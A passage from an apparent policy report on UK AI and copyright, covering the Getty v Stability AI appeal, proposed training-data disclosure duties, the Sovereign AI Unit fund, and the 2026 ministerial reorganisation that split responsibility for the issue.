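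The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an article. She also found that making the model available for download in the UK counted as importing it (Paul, Weiss, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). But she held that the weights were not an infringing copy because they had never contained or stored copies of Getty's pictures (Adde, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, 2026).

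Suppose a researcher abroad photocopies a thousand novels without permission, counts how often each word appears and brings only the table of counts to Britain. On the judge's reading, the table is not an infringing copy, since it contains none of the novels. On Getty's reading it could be one, because making it in Britain would have involved unlawful copying. This seems to stretch the word "copy". But the judge's reading lets a company profit in Britain from copying that might have been unlawful if done here.

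She gave Getty permission to appeal because the point was "both novel and important" and reasonable lawyers could disagree about it. The Court of Appeal heard the case in November 2026, and there was no sign of a judgment by early December. Popple and Acton (2026) point out that the appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy" and will not reopen the question of whether Stable Diffusion stores the pictures.

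A win for Getty would give some foreign developers a reason to care about British copyright. It would matter most to those that let people download their weights. It might not affect the biggest chatbots, because a company that runs its model on American servers sends British customers only the answers and so may not be importing the model. A court might also have to decide whether training in Britain without a licence infringes copyright, since an imported model is an infringing copy only if making it in Britain would have been unlawful.

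### A duty tied to the British market

A disclosure duty could avoid this problem by applying to anyone who offers a model in Britain. Owen Meredith of the News Media Association compared it to the rules for physical goods, which must meet British standards wherever they are made. A developer would break the law by failing to report the material it used, and nobody would have to prove that copying in California was unlawful.

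| What the developer does | Can the photographer sue in Britain over the copying? | Would the disclosure duty apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Trains in Bristol and sells in Britain | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes |
| Trains in California and lets British users download the model | Not over the training; a claim over the imported model depends on the appeal | Yes |
| Trains in California and runs the model there for British customers | Not over the training, and probably not over importation | Yes, if the law covers online services |
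| Trains in Bristol and sells only abroad | Yes, unless an exception applies | No |

The duty would give her information about the two Californian models, but no new right to payment.

The EU has tried to go further. Its AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models there to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, even if they train elsewhere. The copyright academic João Pedro Quintais calls this a "product safety" approach. Another academic, Adam Buick, doubts that it will work. If a developer does all its copying in a country that allows it, the policy has no infringement to prevent, either there or in the EU. The developer can then sell to Europeans while a rival that trains in Europe has to follow stricter rules. A duty to disclose reduces this problem, because a regulator can check whether a company has published a report without deciding which country's copyright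 law applied.

Alina Trapova of University College London suggested using unfair competition law instead. A company that sold a model trained on unlicensed work would be treated as having an unfair advantage over companies that paid. She acknowledged this would be "ambitious" in Britain, which has never had a general law of that kind.

Technology companies warned the Committee that requiring disclosure would drive training abroad. Antony Walker of techUK said a company's lawyers would advise it to "go and train the model in the US". But training abroad would not exempt a company from a disclosure duty tied to sales in Britain.

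The second warning was that companies would keep their products out of Britain. Meta said that burdensome and detailed rules would discourage developers from releasing models. Guy Gadney, who runs the creative technology company Charismatic.ai, said overseas competitors often get leading models weeks before British companies do, and that even two weeks can matter. Ed Newton-Rex of Fairly Trained said he was "perfectly fine" with deterring AI companies that had taken other people's work.

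Gadney's evidence shows that delays can be costly, but British companies already faced them without any British disclosure law, so it is little help in estimating how much a new duty would add. The risk of deterring developers probably depends on how much paperwork the duty requires. Large developers already have to prepare a summary for the EU, and sending the same document to a British regulator would take very little extra work. A searchable list of every work used in training, which some creative organisations want, would give developers a much stronger reason to stay away.

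Ministers would also have to decide who reports on a model that several companies have worked on. If the Bristol start-up adapts an American model, it can list the pictures it added, but it may not know what the American company used. A sensible rule would make each company responsible for reporting its own training data, so the start-up would only have to list its own pictures and name the model it began with.

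### Procurement

Meredith suggested making compliance with UK copyright law a "key factor" when public bodies buy AI. A department choosing a chatbot for its staff could then prefer a supplier that had complied, without waiting for Parliament to pass a new law.

As worded, that test would achieve little, because a developer that trained entirely in California could truthfully say it had complied. Departments would need to ask more specific questions, such as which datasets the supplier used, whether it had licences for them, and whether it would let rightsholders check for their work.

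The government's bargaining power is also uncertain. A small supplier might change its practices to win one public contract, but a large American developer might give up the contract to keep its sources secret, which would leave civil servants with a weaker product. Giving bidders extra marks for disclosure would be safer than excluding every company that refused, at least until officials knew how suppliers would react.

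Slaughter and May says the government replied to each recommendation, but its account doesn't mention procurement, and neither do those by Wiggin and Berry Smith. In *The UK AI policy pivot signalled by new copyright reports*, Pinsent Masons inferred in March that the government was becoming less interested in getting companies to train models in Britain, and more interested in having them build on models trained elsewhere with non-UK data. If that is right, disclosure by foreign developers matters even more to British rightsholders, but ministers may be less willing to risk upsetting those developers.

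### Apertus and OLMo

The Committee did not want Britain to depend permanently on "opaque models trained overseas", and pointed to two language models as better examples. Apertus comes from the Swiss AI Initiative, and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Their developers publish far more than the weights:

- **Apertus:** The Swiss team has released the training code, saved versions of the model from different stages of training, and details of the datasets. It used only publicly available data and removed material from websites that had opted out through robots.txt. It did this "retroactively", so an opt-out could also remove pages that a crawler had collected earlier.
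- **OLMo:** The Allen Institute publishes its training code, intermediate versions, tests and the process it uses to prepare data. The Committee identified the training data as Dolma, a collection of 3 trillion tokens that includes a large amount of material from the web.

This openness could help a novelist find out whether a developer had used her work, which she usually can't do with a commercial chatbot. But neither model is an example of the licensing the Committee wanted. The Committee acknowledged that both had probably been trained on many copyright works, and said only that openness should make it easier for rightsholders to seek payment. Apertus also relies on an opt-out, which the Committee asked ministers to reject in Britain. Because people can download both models, a win for Getty in the Court of Appeal could create more legal risk for them than for a less open model whose weights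 stay on American servers.

The Committee described models like these as "competitive". That was generous for general-purpose use, and is more so now because leading commercial models have improved greatly since Apertus came out in September 2025 and the OLMo version the Committee cited came out in November 2025. Gadney, who wanted Britain to support open models trained on properly paid-for material, accepted that such models might not immediately match the largest commercial systems.

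Apertus and OLMo are good evidence that developers can document their training data in detail, but they don't show that anyone can build a leading model with that level of documentation, or by using only licensed work. A less capable model can still be useful for sorting documents or as a base for a specialised tool.

### The Sovereign AI Unit

The government launched the Sovereign AI Unit's £500 million fund on 16 April 2026, a month before the response. The unit is meant to act like a venture capital firm, according to the UK Government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. It invests £1 million to £10 million in a company in return for shares, according to Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI fund promises fast-tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026). It can also offer a start-up faster visas, help winning early public contracts, and up to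 1 million free hours on public supercomputers' GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models.

Its first investment was in Callosum, which makes software for running AI across different kinds of chips. Six other companies received computing time:

- Prima Mente and Twig Bio, which build models for biology;
- Cosine, which makes coding tools for defence and other regulated industries;
- Doubleword, which helps organisations run AI models;
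- Cursive, which develops AI agents that learn from use;
- Odyssey, which builds models that learn from sights, sounds and words.

The government said it chose the six for their strategic relevance, technical quality, potential to grow and need for computing power. It did not mention copyright or disclosure of training data. An individual company's agreement could still include terms on these, but there is no public sign that such terms are a general condition.

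The fund is also quite different from what the Committee wanted. In paragraph 135, the Committee called for British models whose developers are open about how they train them, whereas the unit backs promising companies in several fields, including some that do not mainly build models. Conditions on copyright would hardly affect Callosum or Doubleword, but they could matter a good deal to Odyssey, if it trains on other people's videos, and to Cosine, because copyright also protects software code.

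### Whether public money should come with conditions

In her statement on 15 May, published by Wired-Gov, Baroness Keeley said the fund gave ministers "the opportunity to insist on enhanced transparency and respect for copyright" from the companies it supports. Ministers could put these conditions in the funding agreements without a new law, and a company that rejected the conditions could look for money elsewhere.

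The free computing time strengthens Keeley's argument. A start-up that trains on a British supercomputer makes copies in Britain, so the start-up is not protected by the territorial limit that defeated Getty's training claim. The government said in its response that such copying needs a licence unless an exception applies. Requiring start-ups to pay for the works they train on, as a condition of the computing time, would therefore mostly repeat the law, but it would also stop the government from supplying computers for unlicensed copying. Requiring disclosure would add a new obligation.

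The main objection is that such conditions would fall on the wrong companies. The developers that have copied the most creative work are large American firms that do not need the fund. A British start-up would have to keep extra records, and the work might let a competitor get ahead. A founder with several offers might also choose a private investor who sets fewer conditions, which would undermine the fund's aim of keeping the best companies in Britain.

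These drawbacks are real but probably small if the condition is modest. At an assumed price of £2 an hour, a million GPU hours would be worth £2 million, and few start-ups would turn that down to avoid listing their data sources. The government could ask them to report only the material they collected themselves and to name any existing model they built on. It could also let them give commercially sensitive details to officials in confidence. Requiring every company to use a fully documented model would be much harder to justify, because it would rule out many of the most capable models.

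The unit also pays for new datasets. Conditions on this funding would be particularly useful because several companies may train on the same dataset, and if its creator failed to get permission for the works in it, all of them could be using those works without permission. Between 16 April and 5 June, the fund offered grants of about $1.3 million to $12 million for AI datasets and automated laboratories, according to the International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026). It planned a larger programme of up to $215 million for later in the year, subject to approval. Ministers could require the winners of those grants to record which works a dataset contains and who gave permission to use them.

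## Who must carry out the promises

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister on 20 July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) nine weeks after it answered the Lords report. DSIT had been responsible for both AI policy and the Intellectual Property Office. Three departments now share the work on AI and copyright. The new government has kept the May position on copyright law and the four promises, but has stopped giving dates for most of the promises. In October, the chair of the Commons culture committee was still asking which minister was in charge.

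### How Parliament can press a minister

No committee can order a minister to keep a promise made in a response, but committees, MPs and peers can make the minister explain a delay in public. This pressure works best when the explanation would be embarrassing.

A committee usually starts with a letter. On 4 September, for example, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. She asked about AI safety and about Matt Clifford, who was taking a job at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public research funder (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She set a deadline of 18 September and said she would publish her letter and the reply. On that day, Chris McDonald, the science minister, answered the questions about Clifford, who had by then resigned as chair. McDonald (2026) described the limits officials had placed on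 Clifford and left the AI safety questions for Narayan to answer separately.

When Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, asked about AI regulation, Narayan (2026) replied within a week but told the committee very little. He enclosed an article he had written for the Times and said the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". His letter did not mention copyright.

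Committees had already pressed ministers on AI and copyright by letter. Onwurah and Dame Caroline Dinenage, the chair of the culture committee, wrote to the technology and culture secretaries on 25 February 2025. The secretaries replied jointly on 21 March, and UK Parliament published the reply. Baroness Keeley wrote to Liz Kendall and Lisa Nandy on 27 March 2026, nine days after the government's March report. They sent her a joint letter on 12 May, and the Lords Committee published it on the same day as the government's response.

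Committees can also invite ministers to give evidence, but cannot force them to attend. MPs and peers can ask questions at any time, although a minister may repeat the previous answer, as Narayan did about the labelling taskforce.

Peers can debate a committee's report, and a minister replies at the end. They debated the Committee's media literacy report on 16 March 2026, but may not have debated the copyright report yet. A debate would put the government's answers on the record, though not from the ministers who run AI, copyright and creative industries policy, because they are all MPs.

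A deadline in an Act is much stronger than a promise. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave ministers nine months to publish an economic assessment and a report on AI and copyright, and they published both on time. No law set a date for the consultation on digital replicas, and the government missed the summer date it had chosen. The change of Prime Minister may explain part of that delay, so the comparison is imperfect. Peers could try to put a deadline for a final decision into another bill, but the Commons would have to agree.

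### Where AI, copyright and the creative industries went

The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet dated 22 July, describes the government's reorganisation. AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office. Science and innovation moved to an enlarged business department, now called the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST). The culture department took on telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service, and became the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS).

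Neither copyright nor the Intellectual Property Office (IPO) appears in the fact sheet. Official pages published by the departments fill most of the gap:

| Responsibility | Before July 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy | DSIT, under Narayan | DBIST, under Narayan |
| AI strategy | DSIT | Cabinet Office, under Narayan |
| Intellectual Property Office | DSIT, under Narayan | DBIST, under McDonald |
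| Online safety | DSIT, under Narayan | DCMS, under Ian Murray |
| Creative industries | Culture department | DCMS, under Murray |

Narayan's previous role covered both AI and the IPO (*Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*). His new role spans two departments but includes neither copyright nor the IPO (*The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*). World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister* reported that the omission had prompted calls for stronger representation of intellectual property at the centre of government.

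A month later, the government confirmed in *New Minister with responsibility for IP* (2026) that McDonald was the minister responsible for intellectual property. The public bodies in his portfolio also include the Copyright Tribunal, according to *Minister of State (Minister for Science, Innovation and Investment)*. The Intellectual Property Office confirms that it is responsible for copyright and that DBIST now sponsors it.

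This split may not be bad for rightsholders. Under the old arrangement, one junior minister both promoted AI and oversaw the copyright office. McDonald does not have to do both, although his department still wants AI companies to invest in Britain. But Narayan now attends Cabinet as AI minister without copyright in his portfolio, so somebody else has to raise copyright when ministers discuss AI.

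The trade body Creative UK argued in *What Andy Burnham’s First Cabinet Means for the Cultural and Creative Industries* that bringing parts of digital and creative policy together in a bigger culture department could help resolve issues such as AI and copyright. Nandy also offers some continuity. She kept her job while Burnham sacked Kendall (Bristol Creative Industries, *Andy Burnham’s new Cabinet*, 2026), and Murray stayed on as one of her ministers (Mann, *CMS dept regains digital brief; Nandy stays put*, 2026). But the copyright office went to DBIST, so Nandy's department cannot settle the matter alone.

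Suppose the Bristol start-up gets free computing time from the Sovereign AI Unit and trains on the photographer's pictures without a licence. Narayan is responsible for Sovereign AI, McDonald for the copyright office and Murray for the photographer's industry. If the photographer wanted public funding to come with a duty to disclose training data, she could reasonably write to any of the three, and each could refer her to another.

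The government also now has an AI Taskforce, separate from the promised taskforce on labels. Its chair, Lord Vallance, knows the copyright dispute from his time as chief scientific adviser, but the taskforce's announced priorities are broader. Narayan said in *AI to power change at the heart of government* that it would concentrate on growth, public services and creating opportunities across the country.

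### A slow reorganisation

Burnham's ministers were slow to explain who would do what. On 22 July, Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that an urgent question in the Lords had put them under pressure to clarify their strategy and funding for AI and science. Two weeks later, Onwurah complained that the distribution of DSIT's teams "remains unconfirmed" by ministers, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026).

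The three senior ministers who inherited DSIT's work finally sent her committee a breakdown on 8 September. They admitted they had still not allocated a "small number of policy areas", Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*. Some staff did not yet know where they would work. Koopman also reported that Nandy would take responsibility for the Information Commissioner's Office. That could help her department with the digital replicas consultation, because data protection law covers some voice cloning.

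The upheaval is a reasonable excuse for some of the missed dates. But the previous government promised the consultation, the taskforce, the review and the working group in March, four months before Burnham took office. It had time to appoint taskforce members or draft a consultation paper, and there is little public evidence that it did either.

MPs reorganised their committees in September. Byrne's committee now covers DBIST, while Onwurah's has lost its department and officially covers only the Government Office for Science, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). That weakens one of the two committees that jointly pressed ministers on copyright in 2025. Onwurah's committee still held a hearing on the break-up on 15 September. The six witnesses listed in the Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) came from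 think tanks, science bodies and the Startup Coalition, and none represented the creative industries.

The Lords Committee is better placed to follow the promises across departments because its remit is defined by subject, covering the media, digital policy and the creative industries.

### Keeley's article and the August statement

Keeley (2026) appealed directly to Burnham in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI*, published in a music magazine on 17 August. She praised him for moving to cut business rates for music venues and said that AI and copyright also needed his "urgent attention". She wrote that unlicensed training was making it harder for musicians to earn a living, and that AI-generated material was undercutting paid commissions. The government had called the creative industries a pillar of future growth, she wrote, and "if it thinks that,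 it should act on it".

In a magazine article, she asked Burnham to look at the Committee's conclusions. This was a sensible request to a Prime Minister who had inherited the response, but he was not obliged to reply.

Phelan's petition for a legal duty to disclose training data did get an answer. DBIST's reply of 27 August is the clearest statement of the new government's position on copyright, and it is very close to what the old one said in May:

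| Subject | The response, May 2026 | The petition reply, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changing copyright law | Not "unless or until it is confident" that reform would meet its objectives | Not "unless it is confident" that changes are workable and support creators, AI companies and the wider economy |
| Exception with an opt-out | No longer preferred, but not ruled out | Not mentioned |
| Licences for training | Developers need them unless an exception applies | Not mentioned |
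| Disclosure of training data | A review, covering best practice | The same review, which will also consider a legal duty |
| Replicas, labels and smaller creators | A consultation, a taskforce and a working group, with dates for the first two | Work on all three continues, with no dates |

The government has therefore adopted the May position, at least for now. It treated the March report as its own work and repeated the conclusion that the government needed to do more before deciding on a long-term approach. It also said that Britain did not have to choose between the creative industries and AI. Both sides can agree with that because it leaves open who should pay for what.

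The two omissions probably mean little. The petition was about disclosure, so officials had no particular reason to discuss the opt-out. They also referred readers to the written statement of 18 March, which was part of the same reset. But the reply gave no assurance to rightsholders who hoped a new Prime Minister would rule out the opt-out exception.

The missing dates are more worrying. A rightsholder who relied only on the August reply could not tell whether ministers were late, which was at least possible in May.

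### Dinenage's letter to Ian Murray

In a September interview with ALCS, the authors' collecting society (*Dame Caroline Dinenage MP*, 2026), Dinenage said "we are no further forward than we were two years ago" and accused the government of "sitting on its hands". Her criticism is fair about the law, which has not changed, but less fair about policy, since ministers have published an economic assessment and dropped their preference for an opt-out.

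She also described a more modest role for government on disclosure than the Lords Committee, which wanted legal duties on large developers and a regulator to enforce them. Asked what greater transparency might look like, she said ministers should bring technology companies and rightsholders together to discuss what measures there should be. Ministers could satisfy Dinenage's suggestion with a series of meetings, although she asked for more in her letter three weeks later.

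She wrote to Murray on 13 October. DCMS had said it would work with other departments on AI and copyright, but Dinenage wrote that it was still unclear which minister and department had "lead responsibility". In the letter, published by the House of Commons, she asked for answers to six questions by 30 October:

1. Who is responsible for AI and copyright?
2. What is DCMS doing to make sure the government's AI strategy reflects copyright and creators' interests?
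3. When will the consultation on digital replicas open?
4. What progress has the government made on the labelling taskforce, and does it still expect an interim report in the autumn?
5. How is the government supporting collective licensing, including for smaller creators?
6. When will it publish the review of creators' control over their works?

The government named McDonald as the minister for intellectual property in August, but that does not settle her first question. A minister can run the copyright office without leading on AI and copyright, which also involves Narayan's AI policy brief and Murray's creative industries brief. The available evidence points to more than one lead. DBIST signed the petition reply, which suggests that it leads on disclosure and changes to copyright law, but Nandy's department said in late November that the replicas consultation would open before the end of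 the year.

The second question may matter more in the long run. The Cabinet Office is responsible for AI strategy, but the copyright office and the creative industries team are both outside it. Murray could give every assurance Dinenage wanted about his own department and still have little influence over the strategy.

No reply had been published by early December, five weeks after the deadline. Murray may have replied privately, or the committee may not have published his reply yet. The November statement from Nandy's department answers the third question, if the consultation opens on time.

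If Murray has not replied, Dinenage could invite him and McDonald to give evidence together, which would make it harder for either to refer her to the other. She could also raise copyright with the Prime Minister. As a committee chair, she sits on the Liaison Committee, which questions him on government policy. He wrote to that committee about AI on 30 November (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*), so she could raise the issue as part of that correspondence.
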